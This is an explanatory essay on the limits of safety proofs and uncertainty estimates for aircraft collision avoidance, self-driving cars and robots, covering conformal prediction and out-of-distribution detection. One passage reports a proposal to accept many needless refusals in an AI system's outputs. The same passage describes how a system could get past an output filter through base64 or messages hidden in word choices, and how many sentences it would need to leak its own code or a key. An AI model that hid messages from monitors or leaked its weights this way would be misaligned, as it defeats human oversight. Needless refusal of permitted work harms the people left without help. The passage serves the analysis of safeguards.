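ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed, is a family of systems that detect a possible mid-air collision and advise the pilot how to avoid it, for example by climbing. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues verified it with hybrid models, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates their first theorem, which, with L for the condition that an advisory is safe, has the form

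$$(\mathit{init} \wedge L) \rightarrow [\,((\mathit{advisory};\,?L \;\cup\; \mathit{skip});\;\mathit{acc};\;\mathit{motion})^*\,]\;\mathit{nocol}.$$

The part in square brackets describes a loop. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test L, or keeps the old one. The aircraft's acceleration is then set, and both aircraft move. The star means the loop can run for any number of rounds. If the flight starts in a state that satisfies *init* and L, the aircraft never collide, whatever choices are made in the loop.

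The theorem relies almost entirely on L, which describes the region of positions and speeds from which an advisory will always be enough, without another one later. L requires the computed positions of the two aircraft to stay far enough apart at every later moment. The theorem does not cover advisories that the real system issues outside this region, so engineers can use L to search for bad advice.

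Among other things, the theorem assumes that the pilot reacts within a stated time. A proof of this kind also needs limits on how the other aircraft flies. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) allowed a wider range of behaviour by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions.

A proof about one component of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, may not prove that a flight is safe. The system advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) explains that its table of advice takes up over 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers, so researchers proposed replacing it with neural networks that need about 3 MB. The design has 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 internal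 nodes.

These networks became a standard test for verification tools. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions of inputs. In 125 of them, the network never switches to a wrong advisory, while in the other 52 the proof rules out only particular wrong ones.

But a proof of this kind covers only a single advisory, and an aircraft follows a sequence of them. A network could advise a weak left turn and a moment later a weak right turn, each acceptable by itself, and the aircraft would continue almost straight towards the other aircraft. To rule that out, the proof has to include how the aircraft moves after each advisory, because that motion changes the network's next input.

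Bak and Tran (2022) analysed an approximation of this complete loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier states could lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory, ideal manoeuvres and another aircraft that only flies straight, and found the early prototype unsafe even under these favourable conditions.

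The easy conditions make the failure more convincing, because any realistic set of conditions would also have to include straight flight by the other aircraft. A proof of safety under the same conditions would have been weak, since real flights are harder. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) also analysed collision-avoidance networks over unlimited time, and found several unsafe in level flight, depending on the previous advisory. These results do not show that an aircraft in service is unsafe or that proofs of safety are out of reach. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved that networks can be safe when the analysis includes the aircraft's motion, although it did so for notional systems and not ones in use.

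### Wider ranges and missing variables

In RSS and ACAS X, each member of the set is a possible history of a few variables, such as position, speed and acceleration. The designer can widen the set by letting these variables take more values. Assuming a longer response time covers a slow computer, and assuming a lower b_min covers worn brakes or ice. Each widening makes the vehicle go slower or keep more distance, and the designer can calculate by how much.

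Cautious assumptions widen the range of values for each variable in a model, but they do not add variables. Suppose a car is following a lorry at a distance of 68 m when a washing machine falls off the lorry and lands 20 m in front of the car. The formula includes only the speeds and braking of two vehicles, so no choice of values can describe this event. Similarly, a theorem about two aircraft does not cover whether an instruction to climb leads one of them into a third. An engineer can add a variable for fallen loads once she has thought of them, but cautious values were supposed to make that unnecessary.

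If we assume that an obstacle may appear anywhere at any moment, only a parked car is safe. Koopman and colleagues similarly argue that if cars treat every parked vehicle as certain to be hiding a child who is about to run out, traffic will be gridlocked day and night.

RSS has another gap of this sort because each rule applies only to a particular scenario, such as following in a lane or crossing a junction. Hasuo proves that a car avoids collisions if, at every moment, some rule on its list applies and the car complies with it. He notes that the number of scenarios is huge and that the proof for even a simple one takes real work. He suggests using the rules to supervise an ordinary controller and relying on that controller alone where no rule applies. The guarantee covers more scenarios as rules are added, and Hasuo rightly says that nobody has to repeat a finished proof, but it cannot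 cover a scenario that nobody has thought of.

Sometimes the model already has a variable for a new kind of event, but the event's value falls outside the assumed range. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, in a comment on Manheim's essay, points out that companies keep selling new forms of personal transport, whose riders move in highly variable ways. The standing pedestrian who can cover 50 cm on foot can cover 1.5 m on a powered board that accelerates at 4 m/s² and brakes at 2 m/s². The model has variables for everything she does, but the car stops outside a circle that is too small.

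### Many causes, few quantities

Cautious assumptions can cover some events that nobody modelled. A boulder, a comet and a head-on crash all affect the car behind in the same way, by stopping the car in front. Nobody could list every such event, but increasing the gap by 25 m, to 68 m, is enough for all of them, so the designer doesn't need to know what might stop the car in front.

Cautious assumptions can cover unforeseen causes of collisions because two bodies collide only if the distance between them shrinks to zero, and only their motion can change that distance. A model that bounds the motion of every nearby body therefore covers causes that nobody has imagined. Koopman and colleagues mention a cargo of slime eels on the road, which did once happen. The eels matter to the car only through their effect on friction. The energy limit for a weight on a spring also covered causes that nobody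 had imagined.

A designer who relies on cautious assumptions must still ensure that her bounds hold for causes she hasn't thought of, and that the car detects every nearby object, including unexpected ones such as a washing machine. Both are hard, but engineers know how to gather evidence on questions about physics and sensors.

Cautious assumptions work less well for harms that do not come from physical contact. Another commenter on Manheim's essay lists ten ways to do harm with self-driving cars, including delivering explosives, stealing the contents of delivery vans and blocking roads for ransom. In most of these, the car could keep a safe distance from everything around it. Manheim replies that other safeguards should handle some of them, such as carrying explosives. That may be right, but it means that the few quantities in the model do not cover all the ways a car can be dangerous.

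Text has no obvious counterpart to distance. For an AI system that might explain how to make a bioweapon, Manheim would permit only outputs that people are reasonably sure are safe, and accept many needless refusals. This is over-approximation again, because it blocks the whole set of possibly harmful outputs. A filter would have to recognise the harmful content. One commenter notes that a system could write its answer in base64, a common way of encoding data as text, and that the filter would have to understand every code the system might use. Manheim's filter would reject anything unintelligible, but that does not address messages hidden in ordinary sentences, for example in the choice between two synonyms.

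A designer can bound the amount of hidden information in a system's output. A participant in the same discussion thinks it is feasible to limit the leak to roughly one bit per sentence, and suggests that this could support a guarantee against leaking a gigabyte. At that rate, a system would need eight billion sentences to leak a gigabyte of its own code, but only 256 to leak a 256-bit encryption key.

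Persuasion is even harder to bound, because nothing in the message has to be hidden. A letter that talks a pensioner out of her savings can be as short as one that wishes her a happy birthday. The harm depends on what she believes after reading it, and bounding that would require a sound model of a reader's mind, which nobody has.

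## Whether a system can measure what it does not know

Cautious assumptions do not change how often the world departs from a model in ways nobody foresaw. Engineers could still manage that risk if the system measured how likely its own model was to be wrong. That measurement would give them the model-failure term of the two-term bound, and a car could slow down whenever it rose. Machine-learning researchers call this uncertainty quantification. Most of their methods have no guarantee. Conformal prediction has one, but it assumes that future cases resemble past ones.

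### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

Suppose a neural network assigns a 50% probability to ice in a picture of a road. The picture may be ambiguous, or the network may have been trained on too few pictures like it. Engineers often distinguish these cases by training an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights, and comparing their outputs. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights. Each run draws new weights from that distribution, so repeated runs on one picture work much like an ensemble.

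Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, start from the standard way to split the uncertainty. It uses the entropy H, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\overline{H(p)}}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here p stands for the probabilities one network gives, and a bar means the average over all the networks. In an ensemble of two, if both networks give ice a 50% probability, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but neither network's prediction has any uncertainty on its own, so all of it is epistemic. If both give 1%, the total is 0.08 bits and the epistemic part is zero, even if the road is covered in ice.

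Toure and Stephens tested the split on a network that grades diabetic eye disease and refers uncertain cases to a doctor, using 39,970 retinal photographs for training and testing. They divided the epistemic part further by diagnosis, because uncertainty between two mild grades matters less than uncertainty about a sight-threatening one. When the network referred cases based on uncertainty about the serious grades, it missed fewer serious cases among those it did not refer. Their summary measure of these misses across a range of referral rates was 34.7% lower than when referrals were based on the undivided epistemic uncertainty. They also found that the quality of the approximate distribution over weights mattered at least as much as the formula.

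Disagreement between networks reveals only some of the reasons a prediction may be wrong. Haußmann and colleagues list four sources of epistemic uncertainty: the randomness of training, the limited size of the data set, misspecification, and a change of conditions after training. Differences between networks with different random starts show the effect of random training and some of the effect of limited data. But because these networks share their design and data, they may still agree when the model is misspecified or conditions have changed. Haußmann and colleagues add that researchers calibrate most methods only for independent cases from one distribution, so whether the reported uncertainty rises under new conditions depends on the method.

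Imagine five networks that learned to predict stopping distances from pictures taken in summer. On an icy road that looks merely wet, they predict 52, 53, 53, 54 and 55 m. The spread is about 1 m, but the car needs 220 m. If we write each prediction as

$$f_i = y + b + e_i,$$

where y is the true distance, b the error that all the networks share and e_i the error peculiar to one of them, then the difference between any two predictions is e_i − e_j. The shared error cancels out. A hundred more networks would measure the spread more precisely and still reveal nothing about b.

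In practice, ensembles often disagree about unfamiliar inputs because their networks tend to extrapolate differently where they have no data. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign, but agreement is only weak evidence that an input is familiar.

### Why a loss function can reward honest probabilities

A more direct approach is to train a network to output a measure of its own ignorance. A forecaster who knows nothing about a coin gives heads a 50% chance before the first toss. After a thousand tosses, 500 of them heads, she still gives it 50%, although she now knows much more about the coin. A second-order predictor is meant to capture this difference by outputting a probability distribution over the possible probabilities of heads. If the forecaster started by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, her distribution after the thousand tosses would have a narrow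 peak around 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points.

Ordinary probabilities are easy to train because of proper scoring rules. A scoring rule sets a penalty that depends on the forecast and on what then happens. Let the forecaster give heads the probability q, and pay (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. If she really thinks that heads has probability p, she expects to pay

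$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the first part depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p, so she does best by reporting what she thinks. A rule is proper if no other forecast does better than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. A network that minimises a strictly proper penalty over enough data will tend towards the true probabilities, even though the data contain only outcomes.

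Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined what happens when researchers extend this idea to second-order predictors. The usual penalty is the average of the ordinary penalty over the reported distribution. For a distribution with mean m and variance s², the forecaster expects to pay

$$(m-p)^2 + s^2 + p(1-p).$$

Any spread adds to the penalty, so the report with the lowest penalty has no spread. Bengs and colleagues show that a learner trained this way reports complete certainty no matter how few tosses it has seen. After a single toss that lands heads, it would report with certainty that the coin always lands heads.

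Some designers add a second penalty for departing from a flat distribution. This stops the collapse, but the width of the result then depends on how much weight they give the second penalty. For reasons like this, Bengs and colleagues consider much of today's epistemic uncertainty quantification arbitrary.

### Why no loss function does the same for ignorance

A cleverer penalty might still work. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any penalty could make an honest second-order report the best one, and concluded that "there seems to be no loss function" that does so. A short argument from their definitions shows why. Whatever distribution Q the forecaster reports, her expected penalty L on the next toss is

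$$\tfrac{1}{2}L(Q,\text{heads}) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(Q,\text{tails}),$$

because she gives heads 50% both before the first toss and after the thousandth. The expression is identical on both occasions, so the same report minimises it on both. No penalty can make the flat distribution her only best report at the start and the narrow peak her only best report at the end. A strictly proper rule for ignorance therefore cannot exist if it scores one outcome at a time.

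The theorems in the 2023 paper are meant to show something stronger, that a second-order rule cannot even be proper if its penalty favours concentrated reports in one specified way or spread-out reports in another. Bengs and colleagues keep the word "seems" because these two cases do not cover every possible penalty. The theorem for categories is also slightly too strong as worded, because the squared penalty applied to the mean of Q meets the theorem's first condition and is proper. The practical conclusion still holds, because that penalty is the same for a flat and a peaked distribution with the same mean, so it gives the forecaster no reason to reveal which one she holds.

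It is hard for a system to measure what it does not know because nobody can observe the right kind of data. An estimated probability of heads can be checked against how often a coin lands heads in repeated tosses, but no fact about the coin determines how ignorant the forecaster should be.

One way round the argument is to score forecasts of several tosses together. Before the first toss, the ignorant forecaster should give two heads in a row a probability of one third, because the coin might be heavily biased. After a thousand tosses she should give it a quarter. Scoring her on pairs could therefore reward her for distinguishing ignorance about the coin from knowledge that it is fair. A system on the road can seldom be scored this way because, as the 2022 paper notes, a learner usually sees at most one outcome in any exact situation. It has to assume that similar situations behave alike,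 which is false when ice looks like wet tarmac.

Bengs and colleagues conclude that a learner needs a prior to learn about its own ignorance. Bengio and colleagues explicitly state the prior behind their harm bounds, but any prior influences how uncertain the learner appears. A forecaster who assumes that nearly all coins are fair might report a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points before seeing a single toss.

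### Imagined futures that look familiar

Planning systems often use disagreement within an ensemble to decide how far to trust a world model learned from camera images. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this disagreement still tracks error when the world model predicts many steps ahead. The study used the model behind Dreamer, a well-known series of learning systems. The model compresses each image into an internal state and predicts how that state will change, so that a controller can practise in the futures it predicts.

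The researchers trained the system five times on each of four simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah run. Each training run lasted a million steps and included an ensemble of five networks that predict the next internal state. For each trained system, they picked the ten starting states on which the ensemble disagreed least and the ten on which it disagreed most. They used the system to predict ten futures of 50 steps from each state, then ran the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the simulator's.

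The errors grew as the imagined futures got longer, whether the starting point was familiar or unfamiliar, but disagreement did not grow. It stayed low when the starting point was familiar, and when it was unfamiliar, disagreement began high but soon fell to the same low level. The model also predicted larger rewards than the simulator gave.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor. The model's predictions tend to drift back towards states that were common in training, whether or not the real body would go there. Once they reach such a state, the ensemble's predictions agree, because each step from a common state is easy to predict. A car's model with this flaw might briefly predict a skid and then continue as if the tyres had regained their grip. When the researchers tried a model that works directly on joint positions and speeds, an unfamiliar start led to unstable predictions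 with high disagreement, which did serve as a warning.

The researchers chose the unfamiliar starting states for their high disagreement, so some later fall in disagreement was likely in any case, which weakens that part of the evidence. The design also could not reveal novel states on which the ensemble agreed from the first step. The results from familiar starts are more persuasive, because the error grew while disagreement stayed low throughout. All the tasks were simulated, and Berger and colleagues describe their evidence for the attractor as qualitative. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones, so the danger lies mainly in long-range planning. This is a problem for any attempt to prove safety inside a learned model, because the proof has to cover long futures in which no new images arrive.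 Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone will not solve this problem.

### When a wrong model fits the data

Tests against new data can expose many bad models, but no test can confirm that a model is right. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro et al., 2026), a review of machine learning in physics, explains why. Under its definition, a model is correctly specified only if it contains the true process, including its hidden variables and causes. Tests can check only the weaker condition that the model reproduces the observations.

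Suppose one model predicts poor tyre grip below 0°C and another predicts it from December to February. If the freezing days in the records were exactly the days in those three months, both models fit the records perfectly. On the first freezing morning in April, the second model will wrongly predict good grip with high confidence, although the earlier records contain no evidence against it.

Error estimates can be wrong too. Astronomers often estimate the distance to a galaxy from its colour and check the method on a smaller sample with precisely measured distances. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn that if this sample contains too many bright, nearby galaxies, it can introduce a bias that nobody notices. The astronomers would then misjudge how uncertain their distances are.

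The review recommends running several different tests, revising the model and starting again. This approach has worked well in physics. In 1998, two teams that expected to measure how fast the expansion of the universe was slowing down found that it was speeding up. In 2014, another group announced that it had detected primordial gravitational waves, but researchers later attributed the signal to dust in our galaxy. Neither mistake hurt anyone, but if a car's model proves to be misspecified on a frosty bend, the car may crash before anyone can revise the model.

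### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction measures how wrong a network has been on cases outside its training data and widens later predictions accordingly. It does not rely on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty.

Suppose a camera system predicts stopping distances, and engineers record 99 further stops to calibrate it. For each stop they compute an error score, the actual distance minus the predicted one. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, say 4 m. The car then adds 4 m to every prediction. With probability at least 90%, the next stop will be no longer than the enlarged prediction.

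The proof needs only counting. Put the score of the next stop together with the 99 others, which makes 100. Assume that the stops are exchangeable, so that every order of the 100 scores is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its own rank is 90 or lower, and the probability of that is

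$$\frac{90}{100} = 90\%.$$

With n calibration cases and an accepted miss rate α, engineers round (n + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number k and use the kth smallest score. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

The argument makes no assumptions about the network. A poor network produces large scores and therefore a wide margin, but the margin is still wide enough 90% of the time. This holds even if the network is misspecified, which makes the result much stronger than any available for ensembles.

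The number of calibration stops limits how low a miss rate the method can guarantee. For a miss rate of one in 1,000, the engineers need at least 999 stops, and for one in a million they need at least 999,999. The rule of three requires numbers of the same order.

*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) applies the method to epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. The predictor outputs a credal set, a set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one. A wide set means high epistemic uncertainty. With a 90% target, the set contains the true distribution in at least 90% of cases on average. This does not contradict Bengs and colleagues, because the training data consist of probabilities instead of single outcomes. In one data set, for example, many people judged each pair of sentences, and the spread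 of their answers served as the label.

Javanmardi and colleagues note that such labels are only noisy versions of the true probabilities. The labels are also harder to get for physical risks. A hundred people can say whether a photograph shows ice, but their votes measure how ambiguous the photograph looks rather than how often cars skid at that spot.

### Average coverage and coverage on ice

The 90% is an average in two respects. First, it is an average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With 99 stops in each set, about one set in ten gives a margin that covers fewer than 86% of future stops. Engineers can allow for an unlucky set by using a higher-ranked score to set the margin.

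The second average is over situations, and it matters more for safety. If nine in ten stops are on dry roads and the rest are on ice, a margin that is always enough on dry roads and never enough on ice has 90% coverage. The guarantee holds even though it gives drivers no protection on ice.

Engineers can restore the 90% on ice by calibrating separately for it. They need at least nine icy stops for that target and at least 999 for a target of 99.9%, and the car has to detect whether the road is icy. They can do the same for ice at night or ice on a slope if they have enough stops in each group. They cannot do it for every exact situation, because most occur only once. They also cannot collect calibration cases for a situation that nobody has thought of.

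### Coverage when conditions change

Exchangeability fails when the world changes after calibration. The damage depends on how much the new distribution differs from the old. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. "The margin was sufficient" is an event, so its probability can fall by at most that distance:

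$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - d_{TV}.$$

If the distance is 0.05, a guarantee of 90% falls to 85%.

Even a small loss of coverage may fall entirely on the most dangerous cases. Suppose that calibration included no ice and that 5% of the new stops are on ice. The margin still covers 90% of the other stops, so it covers 85.5% of all stops even if it fails every time on ice. On ice, the car adds 4 m to a predicted stopping distance that is about 167 m too short.

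The loss also matters more for stricter targets. With a target of 99.9%, the same distance of 0.05 lowers the guarantee to 94.9%, so up to 51 stops in 1,000 may exceed the margin instead of one. The bound on misses, α + d_TV, has the same form as the two-term bound. Calibration reduces α, but d_TV depends on what happens after the calibration data are collected.

Weighted conformal prediction can remove the loss for some changes. Suppose that one stop in 11 was on a wet road during calibration, and that half will be next season. The engineers give each wet stop a weight of 5.5 and each dry stop a weight of 0.55, so that wet and dry roads count equally, and then choose the margin from the weighted scores. This works only if the weights are right, stops on a given surface behave as they did before, and the calibration data include every surface that will occur. No weight can make up for a missing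 surface, such as ice. The method is also less precise than it would be with equal weights, because in a sample of 99 stops, only about nine wet ones would carry half the total weight.

Adaptive versions make no assumption about how conditions change. They adjust the miss rate they aim at after each outcome. Let a_t be that rate in round t, and let e_t be 1 if the prediction missed and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10%,

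$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \eta\,(0.1 - e_t),$$

where η is a small step size. With η = 0.01, each miss lowers the rate by 0.009, which widens the next margin, and each success raises it by 0.001. Adding up T rounds and rearranging gives

$$\text{average of } e_t = 0.1 + \frac{a_1 - a_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

The rate a_t never moves far outside the range 0 to 1. If it falls to 0 or below, the system predicts that anything may happen. That prediction cannot be wrong, so the rate rises again. Because the rate stays within these limits, the last term shrinks as T grows. If the rate starts at 0.1, the average miss rate after 10,000 rounds is within one percentage point of 10%, even if an adversary chooses the events.

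This guarantee holds only in the long run. A car that starts at the target error rate can misjudge 12 icy bends in a row before its margin grows wide enough to cover every outcome, and the theorem still holds. The system must also learn the true outcome after each prediction and be able to continue after an error. The method suits forecasts of electricity demand, where a miss costs money and the next forecast follows an hour later, but it offers little protection against an error that wrecks the car.

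### Robots and cameras that use these guarantees

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to steer a robot through places it has never seen. In simulation, the robot had to reach a goal while keeping 4 m from people, 2 m from trucks, 1 m from cars and 0.5 m from trees. Its software divides the ground into a grid and gives each square a probability for each label, but those probabilities are unreliable.

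The researchers calibrated them on 50 simulated environments whose contents they knew. Each environment's score is the largest error anywhere on its map, at any time and along any route, which they approximated with ten routes. Each environment counts as a single case because frames from one drive are not independent. In a new environment, each square keeps every label that the calibration has not ruled out, and the robot acts on the one that requires the most caution. When trees partly hid a person, for example, the square kept the labels for tree, person and free space, so the robot stayed 4 m away.

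With a 90% target, the robot completed 96.7% of its missions in 61 test environments. A planner that treated the map's probabilities as accurate completed 76.7%, and one that used only the most likely label completed 65.6%. The safer robot took longer routes, averaging 72 m, compared with 66 m and 49 m for the other two.

If every set of labels contains the true one, the robot keeps its distance, so the mission can fail only if some set omits the true label. Calibration limits the probability of that to 10%. Sundarsingh and colleagues exclude collisions with objects that return no sensor signal, which the map shows as free space. The proof also assumes that nothing in the environment moves, including people. The robot can only choose among the labels on its list, so calibration does not limit the chance of meeting something the list leaves out.

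They then varied the number and position of the trees and simulated dusk and dawn instead of midday. The share of environments with every label set correct fell from 90.2% to 80.3%, which is below the target. The share of missions completed fell less, from 96.7% to 93.4%, probably because a wrong label often does no harm. But with 61 environments, that is a difference of only two missions, too few to estimate the effect reliably.

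Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add an explicit figure for the chance that the model does not apply. Their method has three steps:

- From recorded runs, they build a model that gives each probability as a range, wide enough to contain the real system's behaviour with a chosen confidence.
- A program called a model checker computes β, an upper bound on the probability of unsafe behaviour for any system within those ranges.
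- With data from a new environment, they compute γ, the probability that the system there falls outside the ranges.

The result is a nested guarantee. With confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. If we treat both figures as degrees of belief, the probability of harm is at most β + γ. This is the two-term bound with a number in place of the unknown model-failure term.

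To see how γ behaves, suppose that the model allows a camera to miss a stopped car in 1% to 3% of frames, and that every miss rate is equally plausible before any new data is collected. In a new city, the camera misses the car in 2 of 100 frames. This 2% rate is in the middle of the allowed range, but the probability that the true rate lies within the range is only about 51%, because 100 frames are so few. With 4 misses in 100 frames, the probability drops to about 18%. With 20 misses in 1,000 frames, it rises above 95%. The guarantee therefore weakens both when the new city is different and when too little data has been collected there.

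Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial waypoint-following task and on a simulated car that estimates its position from images while climbing a steep hill. They report that the third step reliably distinguished training conditions from changed ones. That step needs recorded runs from the new environment before anyone relies on the result, and its answer depends on a prior. The method also assumes that the car's dynamics are known and that the environment affects only what the camera sees. Fog would therefore affect γ, but a loss of grip would violate the assumptions behind it.

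### What a reported uncertainty certifies

Conformal prediction can also bound the model-failure term of the braking proof, at least for one premise. Suppose a fleet records the lowest deceleration its brakes could deliver on each of 999 journeys, and the lowest of these figures is 6 m/s². If the next journey is exchangeable with these, it has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of setting a new low, so the premise that the brakes can deliver at least 6 m/s² fails with at most that probability.

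The bound applies only to braking. A washing machine falling off a lorry also violates the model's assumptions, and the engineers could not learn how often that happens from a record of decelerations. They could instead record collisions, including those with causes that nobody listed. But that record is just a count of journeys without a crash, and a proof adds nothing to it.

Either figure guarantees how often something happens on journeys like the recorded ones. It holds for the next thousand ordinary journeys, and weighting the records can extend it to a rainier season if they include rain. If the records come from summer, the probability that the braking premise fails in winter can exceed one in 1,000 by as much as the total variation distance between the two seasons. That distance can't be estimated from the summer records alone. Weather records from earlier years can be used to estimate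 it for frost, but no such records exist for a kind of vehicle not yet on sale.

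## Whether a system can recognise a novel event and stop safely

A car that detected ice as it approached could slow down before a failure of the braking premise did any harm, even if nobody can say how often that premise will fail in winter. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on runtime monitors for this, and propose that their self-driving car switch to a backup system outside the modelled scenarios. The switch preserves the guarantee only if the monitor detects the event in time and hands over to a backup that is safe in the new conditions.

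A monitor shrinks the model-failure term of the two-term bound. Let m be the probability that the monitor misses a failure of the model or reports it too late, and let f be the probability that harm occurs even after a timely switch. Then

$$P(H) \le P(H \text{ and } M) + P(\text{not } M)\,\bigl[m + (1-m)f\bigr].$$

If one journey in a thousand encounters ice, and if m is 10% and f is 5%, then the last term falls from 10 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000. Engineers can measure m and f for ice on a test track. They cannot test for an event that nobody has listed, so they need some general reason to believe m is small.

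### Learning to detect what the data do not contain

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when a system can learn to recognise novel inputs. The system trains only on familiar examples, such as labelled pictures of dry and wet roads. In use, it receives a mixture of familiar and novel inputs, and must sort the familiar ones into their classes and label everything else as novel. Fang and colleagues call this task learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as we like to the lowest error that any detector in a given set can reach. The same amount of data must be enough for every combination of familiar and novel conditions under consideration.

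Let R_in(h) be the error rate of a detector h on familiar inputs and R_out(h) its error rate on novel ones. If a share α of all inputs is novel, the overall error is (1 − α)R_in(h) + αR_out(h). When α is unknown, detection is learnable only if, for every α from 0 up to but not including 1,

$$\inf_h \bigl[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)\bigr] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h),$$

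where inf stands for the lowest value that the detectors in the set can reach or approach. The right-hand side is the error we would get by using the best detector for familiar inputs on the familiar ones and the best detector for novel inputs on the novel ones. The condition therefore requires a single detector that is practically the best at both jobs. The learner can't strike a balance between them, because its training data contain no novel inputs and so give no hint of α.

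This condition fails when familiar and novel data overlap. Suppose that 20% of familiar frames show dark, shiny tarmac, and that black ice looks exactly the same to the camera. A detector that flags shiny tarmac catches all the ice but raises a false alarm on 20% of familiar frames, while one that accepts it raises no false alarms but misses all the ice. Each detector makes no errors on one of the two kinds of frame, so the right-hand side is zero. But if half of all frames show ice, the lowest error a single detector can reach is 10%. If one frame in 100 shows ice, flagging gives an error of 19.8% and accepting gives 1%, so the better choice depends on a share that the learner cannot know. No algorithm can fix this, because identical pictures always get the same answer. A different sensor might, such as one that measures road temperature.

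Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap and the set of detectors is simple enough for ordinary learning to succeed. One of their positive results is that detection without overlap is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the set of detectors contains practically every way of sorting them. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of images, but for a one-megapixel greyscale picture that number has about 2.4 million digits. More usefully, they find that detection is learnable for images when the novel ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

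### Letting the amount of data depend on the case

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, get more hopeful results by not requiring a fixed amount of data. They call a task uniformly learnable if a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every case. A task is non-uniformly learnable if the learner always finishes and succeeds, but the number of examples it needs depends on the case.

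If every novel input differs from every familiar one by more than a known distance τ, a detector can avoid accepting any novel input by accepting only those within τ of a familiar training example. Its only errors are false alarms on familiar inputs farther than τ from every example, and these become rarer as examples accumulate. An engineer can measure the false alarm rate on new familiar data and stop collecting examples when it is low enough. She can't say beforehand how long that will take, because familiar inputs may be spread over any range.

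Their results, for inputs that consist of two or more measurements, are as follows:

| What the designer knows | Data needed depends on the case | Data needed fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs never coincide | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| They are always more than τ apart | Learnable | Only if the spread of familiar inputs has a known limit |
| They never coincide, and the density of one of them varies smoothly, within known limits | Learnable | Only if the spread of familiar inputs has a known limit |
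| They never coincide, and the familiar region has no dents or holes | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| The same, and familiar inputs have a density over that region | Learnable | Not learnable |

The first row gives a discouraging result for the case where the designer knows only that novel inputs differ from familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learner can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every such case, where α is the share of inputs that are novel. If 1% of inputs are novel, this bound is 0.99%, so no learner can guarantee much better than the 1% error of a detector that never raises an alarm. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many possible worlds, which differ in what lies between those examples.

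These results limit what a manufacturer can promise before deployment. A uniform result would let the manufacturer tell a regulator in advance how many recorded miles will be enough. If the result is non-uniform, the manufacturer could only promise to keep recording until false alarms on fresh data are rare enough. That promise is still useful, but keeping it may take a long time. For example, if the monitor uses ten measurements and familiar conditions fill a range of 10τ in each, covering that range takes at least four billion examples.

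Both kinds of guarantee depend on τ, an assumption about events that nobody has seen. In the ball construction, the data only reduce false alarms, and the guarantee that no novel event is missed comes entirely from the assumed distance. A mattress on the road probably satisfies that assumption for a camera, but black ice may not.

Garov and Chaudhuri also give the learner the value of α, and under their definitions detection can be learnable even with overlap. "Learnable" here means only that the detector comes close to the best achievable error, which for shiny tarmac still includes missed ice or false alarms.

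### 360 false alarms an hour

Even a detector with excellent scores can be useless if novel events are rare. Suppose that one camera frame in a million is novel, and that a detector catches 99% of novel frames and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. In 100 million frames, it flags 99 of the 100 novel frames and about a million familiar ones, so

$$P(\text{novel} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 10^{-6}}{0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times (1 - 10^{-6})} \approx \frac{1}{10\,000}.$$

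At ten frames a second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour and raises about 360 false alarms, or one every ten seconds. A novel frame appears about once every 28 hours. People would soon ignore the alarms, and a car that pulled over for each one would hardly move.

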